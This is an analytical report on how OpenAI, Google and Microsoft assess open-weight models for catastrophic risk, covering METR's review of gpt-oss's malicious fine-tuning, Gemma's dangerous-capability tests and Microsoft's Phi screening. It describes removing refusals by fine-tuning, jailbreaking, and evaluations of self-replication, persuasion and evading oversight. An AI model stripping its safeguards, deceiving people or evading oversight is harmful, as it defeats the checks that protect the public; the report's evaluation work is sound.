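METR published its own account in October 2025. METR reviewed the method but did not test gpt-oss. The transcripts it saw came from o4-mini, because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice. The reviewers therefore had a chance to improve the tests, but they had to judge the outcome from what OpenAI later published.

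OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned either additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. Sixteen working days passed between the July postponement and the release, which is long enough to fit that limit, though neither METR nor the model card gives dates for the review. The 14-day limit ruled out laboratory studies and probably any large new collection of training data, either of which could have shown whether the fine-tuning was really a worst case.

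METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumed, including those who benefit from someone else's work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate purposes and publishes the result, which others then develop further. OpenAI did not test this route, which exists only because the weights are public.

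METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to send its account to OpenAI for review and approval. It says it did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. Its passage on OpenAI's criteria for High had referred to differences between the early draft of the paper and the published version. METR removed the reference because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in some way relevant to those criteria, but not how they differed.

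### Nine recommendations or eight?

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. This is its own count of what OpenAI implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones made | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's capabilities | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ways to reduce the risk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests for information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
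| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

METR also writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations. The model card gives no separate total for METR. Instead, OpenAI counts all the reviewers' recommendations together and says it acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent.

The difference between nine and eight most likely comes from METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI counts this request as implemented because it clarified the text and explained why it was keeping ProtocolQA, the set of questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols. METR considers the request only partly addressed and leaves it out of the eight. OpenAI says it implemented all six of METR's urgent recommendations, and METR disagrees only about this one.

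The totals also don't match in other ways. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. Even if all five were urgent, METR's count would allow only 11 urgent recommendations in total, one fewer than OpenAI reports. Two reviewers may have made the same recommendation and rated it differently.

Outside advice led OpenAI to add training material on debugging protocols and to create TroubleshootingBench, the test set based on unpublished laboratory procedures. METR also prompted more checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI fixed the problems and reran every model.

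The advice on ProtocolQA conflicted. One urgent recommendation, which OpenAI rejected, was to drop the test from the assessment because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. METR considered it especially important, noting that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Without ProtocolQA or a replacement such as TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI would have had to explain why a model that beat experts on every biology test in the assessment was still below High.

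### The dispute over the criteria for High

METR asked OpenAI to state what would make a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat, and to justify the answer. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers more than test scores. When METR raised the point again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

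The two answers are compatible, because the Safety Advisory Group can weigh other evidence alongside preset scores. But pre-registration normally means recording a criterion before seeing the results, where others can later check it, so that nobody can change it to suit the outcome. Outsiders can't check a record that a company keeps private.

By OpenAI's figures, the modified gpt-oss beat at least one human baseline on the long-form questions, tacit knowledge and virology troubleshooting, but fell short on ProtocolQA. Both gpt-oss and o3 would have been rated High if the rule required beating experts on three of these four tests, but not if it required all four. The rating also depends on which expert baseline OpenAI uses for tacit knowledge.

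In the model card, OpenAI calls ProtocolQA a required part of the assessment. In its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, it says some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, although passing them doesn't prove that it has. The simplest reading of these statements is that OpenAI rates a model below High if it clearly fails at debugging protocols, however well it does on other tests.

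The model card also gives one indicative numerical threshold, the expert baseline of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI added this test during the review, so readers can't tell whether it chose the threshold before or after seeing the models' scores. It also doesn't say whether a model that reached 36.4% would count as High.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and o3 scored about 39% on ProtocolQA in the gpt-oss study. If OpenAI applied its criteria consistently, 39% was not enough for High, and the modified gpt-oss scored 11 points lower. This comparison makes the finding for gpt-oss fairly credible even without published thresholds, but it relies on the earlier judgment about o3, which depended on the same unpublished criteria.

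The secrecy would matter more for a stronger open model. If a model scored 45% on ProtocolQA, above o3 and the median expert but below the experts' consensus score, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether releasing it complied with the framework.

### Reasons to keep the thresholds private

METR reports no explanation from OpenAI for withholding the thresholds, but doing so could help prevent developers from training models to score just below them. A High finding in effect rules out an open release, so a team that wanted to release a model openly would have a reason to do this. Withholding the thresholds from the public prevents it only if the people training the model don't know them either, and OpenAI has not said who does.

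A detailed justification could also help an attacker, because it would show which steps OpenAI believes stop novices from making a weapon. This is a reasonable concern about publishing the threat models behind the thresholds, but a less convincing one about publishing the scores set as thresholds. OpenAI has already disclosed that gpt-oss is weakest at debugging protocols and published its results beside those of human experts, so an attacker would learn little more from a pass mark.

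The argument for flexibility is stronger. Tests can turn out to be faulty, as the early version of ProtocolQA did, and a company that had promised to follow a fixed score might feel bound by a bad measurement. If it changed the score publicly, critics could accuse it of changing the standard to suit itself, even when the change was right. METR acknowledges that new tests make fixed thresholds difficult. It would prefer published thresholds that stay the same across models, but suggests as a compromise that developers update them regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

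None of these arguments explains why OpenAI could not show the thresholds to METR in confidence. METR was already bound by a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had given it a detailed description of the data used to make the model more dangerous. A reviewer who had seen the thresholds beforehand could at least have confirmed that OpenAI kept to them.

### What outsiders have been able to test since

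Because the weights are public, researchers can examine gpt-oss more closely than they can OpenAI's hosted models, and can fine-tune it and publish their findings without permission. OpenAI encouraged some of this work with a $500,000 contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, including gpt-oss, and found DeepSeek's far easier to jailbreak.

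Such comparisons help companies choose a model to build on. They are of little use for checking the Safety Advisory Group's finding, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusals and doesn't need a jailbreak. To check that finding, an outside team would have to repeat the malicious fine-tuning, ideally with a larger budget and more time. The team would need its own biology training data and training system, because OpenAI published neither. To compare results, it would also need OpenAI's private question sets or equivalents.

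### OpenAI's policy on open weights since gpt-oss

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to check whether a piece of content breaks a written policy that a developer provides. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier worst-case estimates still applied because it had added no biological or cybersecurity training data. This follows the framework's rule that an adapted version of a model below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures. Reusing the estimates is reasonable for a content classifier, but any error in the original finding carries over to the models derived from it.

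Since then, OpenAI's main launches have been models that it hosts. The releases it listed from late September to early November 2026 included GPT-6, several smaller models in the same family and an image generator. It offers all of these through its own products and API.

When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document has no rule for open-weight releases. The closest provision is that OpenAI will consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. The list of security measures refers to protecting "unreleased model weights", which avoids requiring OpenAI to guard weights it has published.

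A model the size of gpt-oss might not be covered by the 2026 document at all. The document applies to models covered by Californian and European rules, which depend largely on how much computing went into training. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and California's law sets its line at $10^{26}$. An H100 chip performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. The 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b therefore come to

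$$2.1\times10^{6}\ \text{hours}\times3600\ \text{seconds per hour}\times10^{15}\approx7.6\times10^{24}$$

operations at most, and real training runs fall well short of a chip's maximum speed. The Preparedness Framework has no such cutoff, so it would be the main policy governing a similar release.

If OpenAI released a larger open model that the 2026 document did cover, some of the document's plans would be hard to carry out. OpenAI writes that it may be best to address harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model in influence operations, through measures like monitoring after deployment instead of tests beforehand. But OpenAI can't monitor a model that runs on other people's computers, so an open release would have neither the monitoring nor the tests.

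OpenAI is now revising the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), published in August. The changes OpenAI described that month concern monitoring, alignment and the security of its own research systems, and it did not mention open weights. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards such as sandboxing, blocking and monitoring, most of which work only while the company controls the model.

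It is also unclear who would carry out the next worst-case test. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The April 2025 framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the test method, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, or to seek outside reviewers' advice before the release.

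## Google's Gemma models under the Frontier Safety Framework

Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and publishes the weights of a family of smaller models called Gemma. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, builds both. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Gemma had passed one billion downloads.

Google published the most about dangerous capabilities in 2024 with Gemma 2, when it released scores for hacking, self-replication and persuasion. For Gemma 3 it published a short finding about weapons knowledge. Gemma 4 is by far the most capable generation, but neither its technical report nor its model card contains any dangerous-capability results.

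### The thresholds in version 3.1

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026, has five critical capability levels and two lower, tracked levels. For each critical level, Google recommends how well a developer should protect a model's weights, using a scale from RAND, a research organisation.

| Danger | Type of level | What a model at this level does | Security for weights |
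|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | No set level |
| CBRN | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm | 2+ |
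| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | No set level |
| Faster AI research | Critical | Has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Critical | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Unlike OpenAI, Google does not put a number on "severe", and its framework does not describe the scenarios against which Google measures a model's help with weapons. Outsiders therefore can't apply these levels to a model.

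Before Google first releases a new frontier model, it runs what it calls early warning evaluations. Each critical level has an alert threshold set somewhat below it. If a model reaches the threshold, Google analyses it more closely and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. The gap between the threshold and the critical level gives Google time to prepare before a later model reaches that level.

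### What the framework says about released and stolen weights

Google wants strong security for a model's weights because anyone who obtains or alters them may be able to remove all of its safeguards. It recognises that publishing the weights creates the same risk.

But Google's reason for recommending only level 2+ for CBRN applies to theft, not release. Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, since defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but it argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. If Google published the weights, those people could download them.

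Of the safeguards that Google lists against misuse, only the safety training stays in the weights after a download.

When a model has reached a threshold, Google may consider how likely people are to disable its safeguards and how much its capabilities might improve after the assessment. Both factors are especially important for open models. But the framework doesn't require Google to consider them for a model it has found to be below every threshold, the kind it is most likely to release openly.

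Unlike OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks, Google's also doesn't name fine-tuning as part of testing. Google says it tries to test models with suitable scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools), extra computation and "other augmentations". Those augmentations could include fine-tuning, but Google doesn't commit to it, even for models whose weights it plans to release.

### Which models Google has to assess

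Google requires a full assessment only for frontier models, which it defines by comparison with its other models. The standard for counting as frontier therefore rises as Gemini improves, while the misuse thresholds stay the same. A model as capable as Google's best system of 2025 could fall outside the frontier category in 2026 and still be as close to the misuse thresholds as before.

Even the screening of other models is optional, and the framework gives no benchmark score that would trigger a full assessment.

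Google also does not promise in the framework to publish a finding that a model is below a threshold, so Google decides what the public learns about Gemma. The framework's disclosure section mainly covers what Google would share with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

### Gemma 1 and the first arguments for release

Google released the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, in early 2024, before it had a safety framework. The Gemma Team acknowledged in *Gemma* (2024) that the release was irreversible and that they couldn't stop bad actors from fine-tuning the models for malicious purposes. Google's terms of use prohibited harmful uses, but the team didn't claim that the prohibition would prevent such uses.

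Google gave two reasons for releasing Gemma openly. It expected the models to have "a negligible effect" on overall risk because larger systems were already available, and it thought they would be useful for research, auditing and building products. Its principle was that testing and safeguards should be proportionate to a model's potential risks. Google said it might consider more extensive testing, staggered releases or other ways of giving access as capabilities advanced.

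The safety scores in the report came from public benchmarks for toxic language, social bias and truthfulness. These are reasonable tests for a chatbot, but they don't measure whether a model can help someone carry out an attack.

### The dangerous-capability tests of Gemma 2

Google tested Gemma 2 much more widely a few months later. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) compares the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, with two closed Gemini models. The developers tested the instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained to follow requests and behave safely, and the paper reports no attempt to fine-tune it for harm. The table gives some of the results.

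| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hacking puzzles solved (of 76) | 34 | 28 | 62 |
| Google's own hacking puzzles solved (of 13) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hardest hacking puzzles solved (of 13) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-replication tasks completed (of 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps completed within those tasks (of 45) | 22 | 16 | 25 |
| People persuaded to click a suspicious link | 34% | 18% | 36% |

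The self-replication tasks tested skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines and pay for its own computing, such as setting up a language model on a cloud server. Gemma 2 completed about half of the individual steps but none of the full tasks, not even the easiest, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet. It did little better than chance on most tests of spotting security flaws in code.

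Gemma 2 was good at building rapport in the persuasion studies, where 80% of human participants felt a personal connection with it and 75% said they would speak to it again, more than for any of the Gemini models tested. It was much worse at deceiving people about facts. When people argued for a false answer to a simple question, they shifted participants' beliefs towards it by 23 percentage points on average, while Gemma 2 had essentially no effect.

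For CBRN, Google used multiple-choice questions and reported only that the models' knowledge was "low". It gave no scores.

These results are good evidence that Gemma 2, as released, was far from able to carry out serious attacks by itself. They also show that a model's size was already an imperfect guide to its danger. Gemma 2 was much smaller than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model in Google's first Gemini generation, but it solved more of the easy hacking puzzles and completed more of the self-replication steps.

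### Gemma 3 and the move to fewer tests

By the time Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it had adopted the framework and revised it once. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the irreversibility of releasing weights "requires rigorous risk assessment". But the team also announced a "streamlined" set of tests. Its rule of thumb was that thoroughly testing a more capable model often provides enough assurance about less capable ones, so it would reserve deeper tests for models that might pose a heightened risk.

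Google made one exception by repeating the multiple-choice CBRN tests, because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than its predecessor. It again found the model's CBRN knowledge to be low, but gave no scores. It reported no tests of hacking, self-replication or persuasion.

The rule of thumb works well for Gemma 3. Gemini 2.0 Pro beat the largest Gemma 3 model on every general benchmark that Google reported for both, including by 22 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A few months later, Google tested the even stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it reached no critical capability level, so it would be surprising if Gemma 3 had reached one. The multiple-choice results also support this conclusion, since a model that lacks the basic knowledge is unlikely to be much help with a weapon.

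But the rule only works if the stronger model is below the threshold. In the invented example, Alder Large was above it, so Alder couldn't tell from that result whether Alder Small was too. As Google's closed models approach the critical levels, testing them will become less useful for judging whether Gemma is safe to publish.

The rule also assumes that people will use both models in similar ways. Google can control who fine-tunes Gemini and for what, but it cannot do this for Gemma. A finding that Gemini is below a threshold without harmful fine-tuning does not cover a weaker model that someone has fine-tuned for an attack.

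### What Google published about Gemma 4

Gemma 4 is a family of five models, the largest with 31 billion parameters and the smallest designed for phones. Google added the 12-billion-parameter model in June 2026 (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*), about seven weeks after version 3.1 of the framework took effect. Version 3.0 probably covered the other four, since Google's product page gives scores for them dated 2 April, before version 3.1 took effect.

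The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) states that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". The results it describes are from content safety tests, which checked whether the models produce material that Google's policies forbid: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The report describes few violations and major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category, but gives no figures.

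The report mentions the Frontier Safety Framework in one sentence, where the developers say they balance development speed with targeted testing while upholding the framework's commitments. It cites Google's original 2024 announcement, although Google had revised the framework three times by the time the report came out. Google DeepMind's model card doesn't mention the framework.

Google says it tested Gemma 4 "without safety filters". Such filters are usually separate from the model, and switching them off doesn't remove the model's own training to refuse, so these were tests of the model as released rather than worst-case tests.

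An attacker may not need to remove the refusals from Gemma 4, because Google publishes each model in both an instruction-tuned and a pre-trained version. The pre-trained version has not had the training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It is harder to use as an assistant, but someone can fine-tune it to answer questions without training it to refuse. Google reports its benchmark results for the instruction-tuned versions.

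It isn't clear which evaluations "the same" refers to. For Gemini, Google runs both content-safety tests and framework tests, and Google DeepMind published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemma 4 report and model card don't include a framework assessment or refer to one. Google may have run the framework tests without publishing the results, or decided from general benchmarks that Gemma 4 didn't need them. Either would be compatible with the framework.

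In the Gemma 4 report, Google also omits its earlier rule about testing more capable models, its claim that the release would have a negligible effect on risk, and its discussion of irreversibility. It says only that it shares models when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google explained why it tested Gemma 3 less than earlier models, but for Gemma 4 it published neither dangerous-capability results nor a reason for leaving them out.

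The terms of use have also become more permissive. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, unlike the first Gemma's terms, has no list of forbidden uses. This probably makes little difference to a determined attacker, who would have ignored the list anyway.

### A comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro

One way to estimate how dangerous Gemma 4 might be is to find a Gemini model with similar general abilities that Google did assess. A useful starting point is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics written to be hard even for people with a search engine. The largest Gemma 3 model answered 42.4% correctly, and Gemma 4 31B answered 84.3% correctly.

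The improvement is even larger than it looks, because each question has four options and guessing alone would score about 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score $s$ is then

$$s = k + 0.25(1-k)$$

By this rough measure, Gemma 3 scored about 23% and Gemma 4 scores about 79%. Part of the gain comes from a new thinking mode, in which Gemma 4 works through a problem before answering. Anyone who downloads the model can use that mode.

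The closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4%, according to its Google DeepMind page. The gap between it and Gemma 4 31B is about four questions, which could easily be chance. The two models are also close on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of academic questions, where Gemma 4 scored 19.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% without tools.

Google ran its full set of framework tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was much better than Gemini 2.0 Pro. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports the results and concludes that the model reached no critical capability level. In CBRN, experts found some answers precise and potentially actionable, but the model did not consistently help with all the key steps. In AI research, its best solutions to a set of engineering problems scored 50% to 125% of the best experts' scores. It passed two of five stealth tests and two of eleven situational awareness tests.

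In cybersecurity tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the 76 easy puzzles and 11 of the 13 that Google wrote itself. Gemma 2 had solved 34 and 1, respectively, although Google may not have run the tests in exactly the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved 6 of 12 hard challenges in a newer set based on the skills used in real attacks. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks and that a model released in the next few months might reach the critical level. Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

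If Gemma 4 31B resembles Gemini 2.5 Pro in these areas too, it is below the 2025 critical levels. This is the best reason in Google's published results to think that releasing it was consistent with the framework. But on the same assumption, Gemma 4 would also have passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google's usual response of adding safeguards would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

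Google designed its alert thresholds for models that it keeps testing and updating. It sets them so that a model below a threshold is unlikely to be followed by a model above the critical level before the next round of tests. The safety margin for a hosted model only has to last until those tests, but the margin for an open model has to cover every later improvement in fine-tuning and tools for as long as people use the weights.

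The comparison has other limits. Two models can have the same score in general science but differ in dangerous skills, just as OpenAI's modified gpt-oss matched o3 on some biology tests but not others. Google describes testing Gemini 2.5 Pro for hacking with a simple program for planning and running commands, and with 10 to 50 attempts at each challenge, but does not mention fine-tuning the model for attacks. The result is therefore not a worst-case estimate for Gemini, let alone Gemma.

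Google has changed the thresholds as well. In 2025, the cyber level required a model to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In version 3.1, the test is whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale. The tracked level for CBRN did not exist in 2025, so the finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show that a similar model would be below it. This matters most for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which Google released after introducing that level and which scored 78.8% on GPQA Diamond.

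The most useful missing test is probably one for cybersecurity, the area where Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to a critical level. Gemma has also become much better at related skills. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, scores rose from 29.1% to 80.0% on a set of programming problems and from 4% to 36% on difficult command-line tasks. Google last published hacking scores for a main Gemma generation in 2024.

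### Is a small model a safer model?

Google's case for proportionate testing is reasonable in principle. Thorough tests take experts' time, so testing every small model as carefully as the flagship would leave less time for the flagship. Google has also released many models plainly too weak to approach any threshold. It would have been a waste to run a full set of weapons tests on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which scored worse than guessing on GPQA Diamond.

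It is hard to know which models are plainly too weak to need testing. Size used to be a convenient guide, but developers keep getting more capability from each parameter. About a year after Gemma 3 came out, the smallest Gemma 4 model, which uses the equivalent of 2.3 billion parameters, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 overall. It scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, one point more than the older model. A developer that had set a minimum size for testing in 2025 would have had to lower it by a factor of ten to catch the same abilities in 2026.

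Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, advertises this trend with a chart of performance against size, in which Gemma 4 31B stands out as small and strong. People comparing its answers with those of other models rated it far above gpt-oss-120b, which has almost four times as many parameters, and about level with models more than ten times its size. These ratings measure how much people like a model's answers, not whether it is dangerous, but they are evidence against assuming that a model with 31 billion parameters must be far behind a much larger one.

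Small size also makes a model easier to misuse. When compressed, Gemma 4 31B takes up about 19 gigabytes and fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

A model's size still indicates how many facts it can store. Gemma 3 27B reasoned nearly as well as the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro on a set of mathematics problems, scoring 89.0% against 91.8%. But on SimpleQA, which tests short and often obscure facts, it scored only 10.0% against Gemini's 44.3%. This limited recall is some protection against misuse in biology, where a novice may need many specialised details.

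A search engine can make up for some missing knowledge. When Google let two Gemma 4 models use search on Humanity's Last Exam, the 26-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.7% to 17.2% and the 31-billion-parameter model's rose from 19.5% to 26.5%. Missing knowledge is also likely to be less of an obstacle in hacking, where a model can try something, read the error message and try again.

Google can also screen models by general benchmarks, which would clearly show that Gemma 4 is much more capable than Gemma 3. Google repeated the CBRN tests for Gemma 3 because the model performed better in science. The improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was far greater, so by the same reasoning Google should have tested Gemma 4 at least as thoroughly. If it did, even a short published statement of the results would have answered the objection.

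### Specialised versions of Gemma

Google also trains versions of Gemma for particular fields. TxGemma is for drug development, and MedGemma is for medicine. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of MedGemma. In December 2026, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs, according to *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026).

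The framework doesn't automatically require a separate assessment for such models. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A new version of a frontier model needs a full assessment only if meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance could undermine the earlier finding that its risk was acceptable. Google has more discretion if the original model was not at the frontier.

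General benchmarks are a poor way to make that decision for a specialised model. Extra training in biology could make a model much better at one dangerous task while its score on general science questions stays the same or even falls. Google also cannot argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-safeguard, that it added no biological training data. Most medical uses, such as interpreting X-rays, have little to do with weapons, but a model that predicts how chemicals affect living cells should have its own test before release.

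## Microsoft's Phi models under the Frontier Governance Framework

Phi is a family of small language models that Microsoft trains largely on text generated by other AI models and publishes as open weights. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, came out in December 2024, two months before Microsoft first published its Frontier Governance Framework. A model of its size probably wouldn't enter even the first stage of assessment under the framework's current rules. The safety tests Microsoft published for Phi-4 cover harmful content, such as hate speech or illegal advice, and don't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

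### Leading indicators, then a deeper assessment

Microsoft last revised the framework in February 2026. It tracks five dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for the last two.

In the first stage, Microsoft runs what it calls a leading indicator assessment. This doesn't test for these dangers directly but measures six general abilities that Microsoft considers precursors to them: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because easier tests can't separate strong models from very strong ones. Each benchmark must also have enough questions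 to smooth out random variation in a model's answers.

A model enters this stage if it falls under frontier-AI laws, such as those of the European Union, California and New York, or if Microsoft fine-tunes an existing model, its own or another company's, with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft runs the assessment during and after pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text), after the later training that turns the model into an assistant, and before deployment. It then repeats the assessment at least every six months.

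A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to the second stage, the deeper capability assessment, which has three parts. Microsoft first tests for the dangerous capability itself, bringing in outside experts where it sees fit. It also tries to draw out the model's full ability through fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, with an effort scaled to what the relevant attackers could afford. Finally, it may weigh outside factors, including how much the model adds to what existing tools already offer. The result is a grade for each danger:

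| Grade | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't respond, or gives only public information | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple steps for a low-skilled attacker | Does a few hours' work but needs people to fix complex errors |
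| High | Meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or a person with a science education with a known one | Meaningfully helps a low-to-medium-skilled attacker cause major disruption | Does several days' general work, or most coding at expert level |
| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or an expert team defeat hardened targets | Automates AI research at a fraction of the human cost |

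If a model's grade is High or Critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and tests the model again, and it may deploy the model only once the grade falls to Medium or Low. Executives make the final decision.

### What the framework leaves open about open weights

Microsoft has no separate rule for publishing weights, and parts of its grading scheme fit open models badly. A model can get a Low grade for weapons because it doesn't respond to dangerous questions, but an attacker can change that behavior with a little fine-tuning. Refusal training is also the first safeguard that Microsoft lists for lowering a model's grade from High to Medium. Testers who fine-tune the model properly in the second stage should find out what it can do without its refusals, but Microsoft doesn't state that a safeguard counts towards an open release only if it still works after the weights are public.

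Under the most relevant provision, Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, and it gives "the ability to fine-tune the model" as an example. Publishing the weights gives that ability to everyone. But the provision covers only models that have already had a deeper assessment, so Microsoft can publish the weights of a model that stopped at the first stage, or never entered it, without a new test.

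### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In the first version, from February 2025, Microsoft promised to screen any model that its teams were optimizing for frontier capabilities or that it expected might have them, plus any model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to pre-train. The 2026 version replaces both conditions with whatever the law covers. This widens the scope for large models, because the European threshold is ten times lower. For small models it narrows the scope, because Microsoft no longer promises to screen a model just because it expects the model to be unusually capable. (European regulators can also designate a model on grounds other than computing power.)

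Microsoft also used to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, but now repeats it only after a material change. It added loss of control and manipulation to its list of dangers, introduced the one-third rule for fine-tuning, and now reviews the framework every twelve months instead of every six.

Microsoft also removed its definition of frontier capabilities, a change not listed in the change log. Under the 2025 definition, a model had frontier capabilities if it significantly surpassed the best existing models in one of the six abilities or outperformed them in most of the six. Microsoft still uses the term in the 2026 text to decide which models go on to the second stage, but no longer defines it.

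Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), published in September, states that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That may be true of what Microsoft does, since it can still screen models that no law covers. But its published commitment is now weaker for small, capable models, the kind it usually releases openly.

### Phi-4 in the first stage

The framework required nothing of Phi-4, which Microsoft had already announced. It is still possible to estimate how the model would have fared. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, put its pre-training at about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives

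$$6\times(14\times10^{9})\times(10\times10^{12})\approx8.4\times10^{23}$$

operations. That is about a twelfth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of California's, so the 2026 version would almost certainly not have covered Phi-4. The 2025 version would have covered it only if Microsoft had thought of it as a potential frontier model, and Microsoft presented it as a strong model for its size.

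Suppose Microsoft had run the first stage anyway. These are some of the scores it published, with GPT-4o, the larger OpenAI model that served as Phi-4's teacher, for comparison:

| Benchmark | Phi-3 (14B) | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 67.8 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
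| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 28.1 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

MATH and HumanEval were already too easy to meet Microsoft's 70% rule. On GPQA, Phi-4 answered about 11 more of the 198 questions correctly than its teacher model, a difference that could be due to chance. It scored well below the teacher on LiveBench. Its very low SimpleQA score partly reflects training to decline to answer instead of guessing, but it also fits the pattern that small models store fewer facts.

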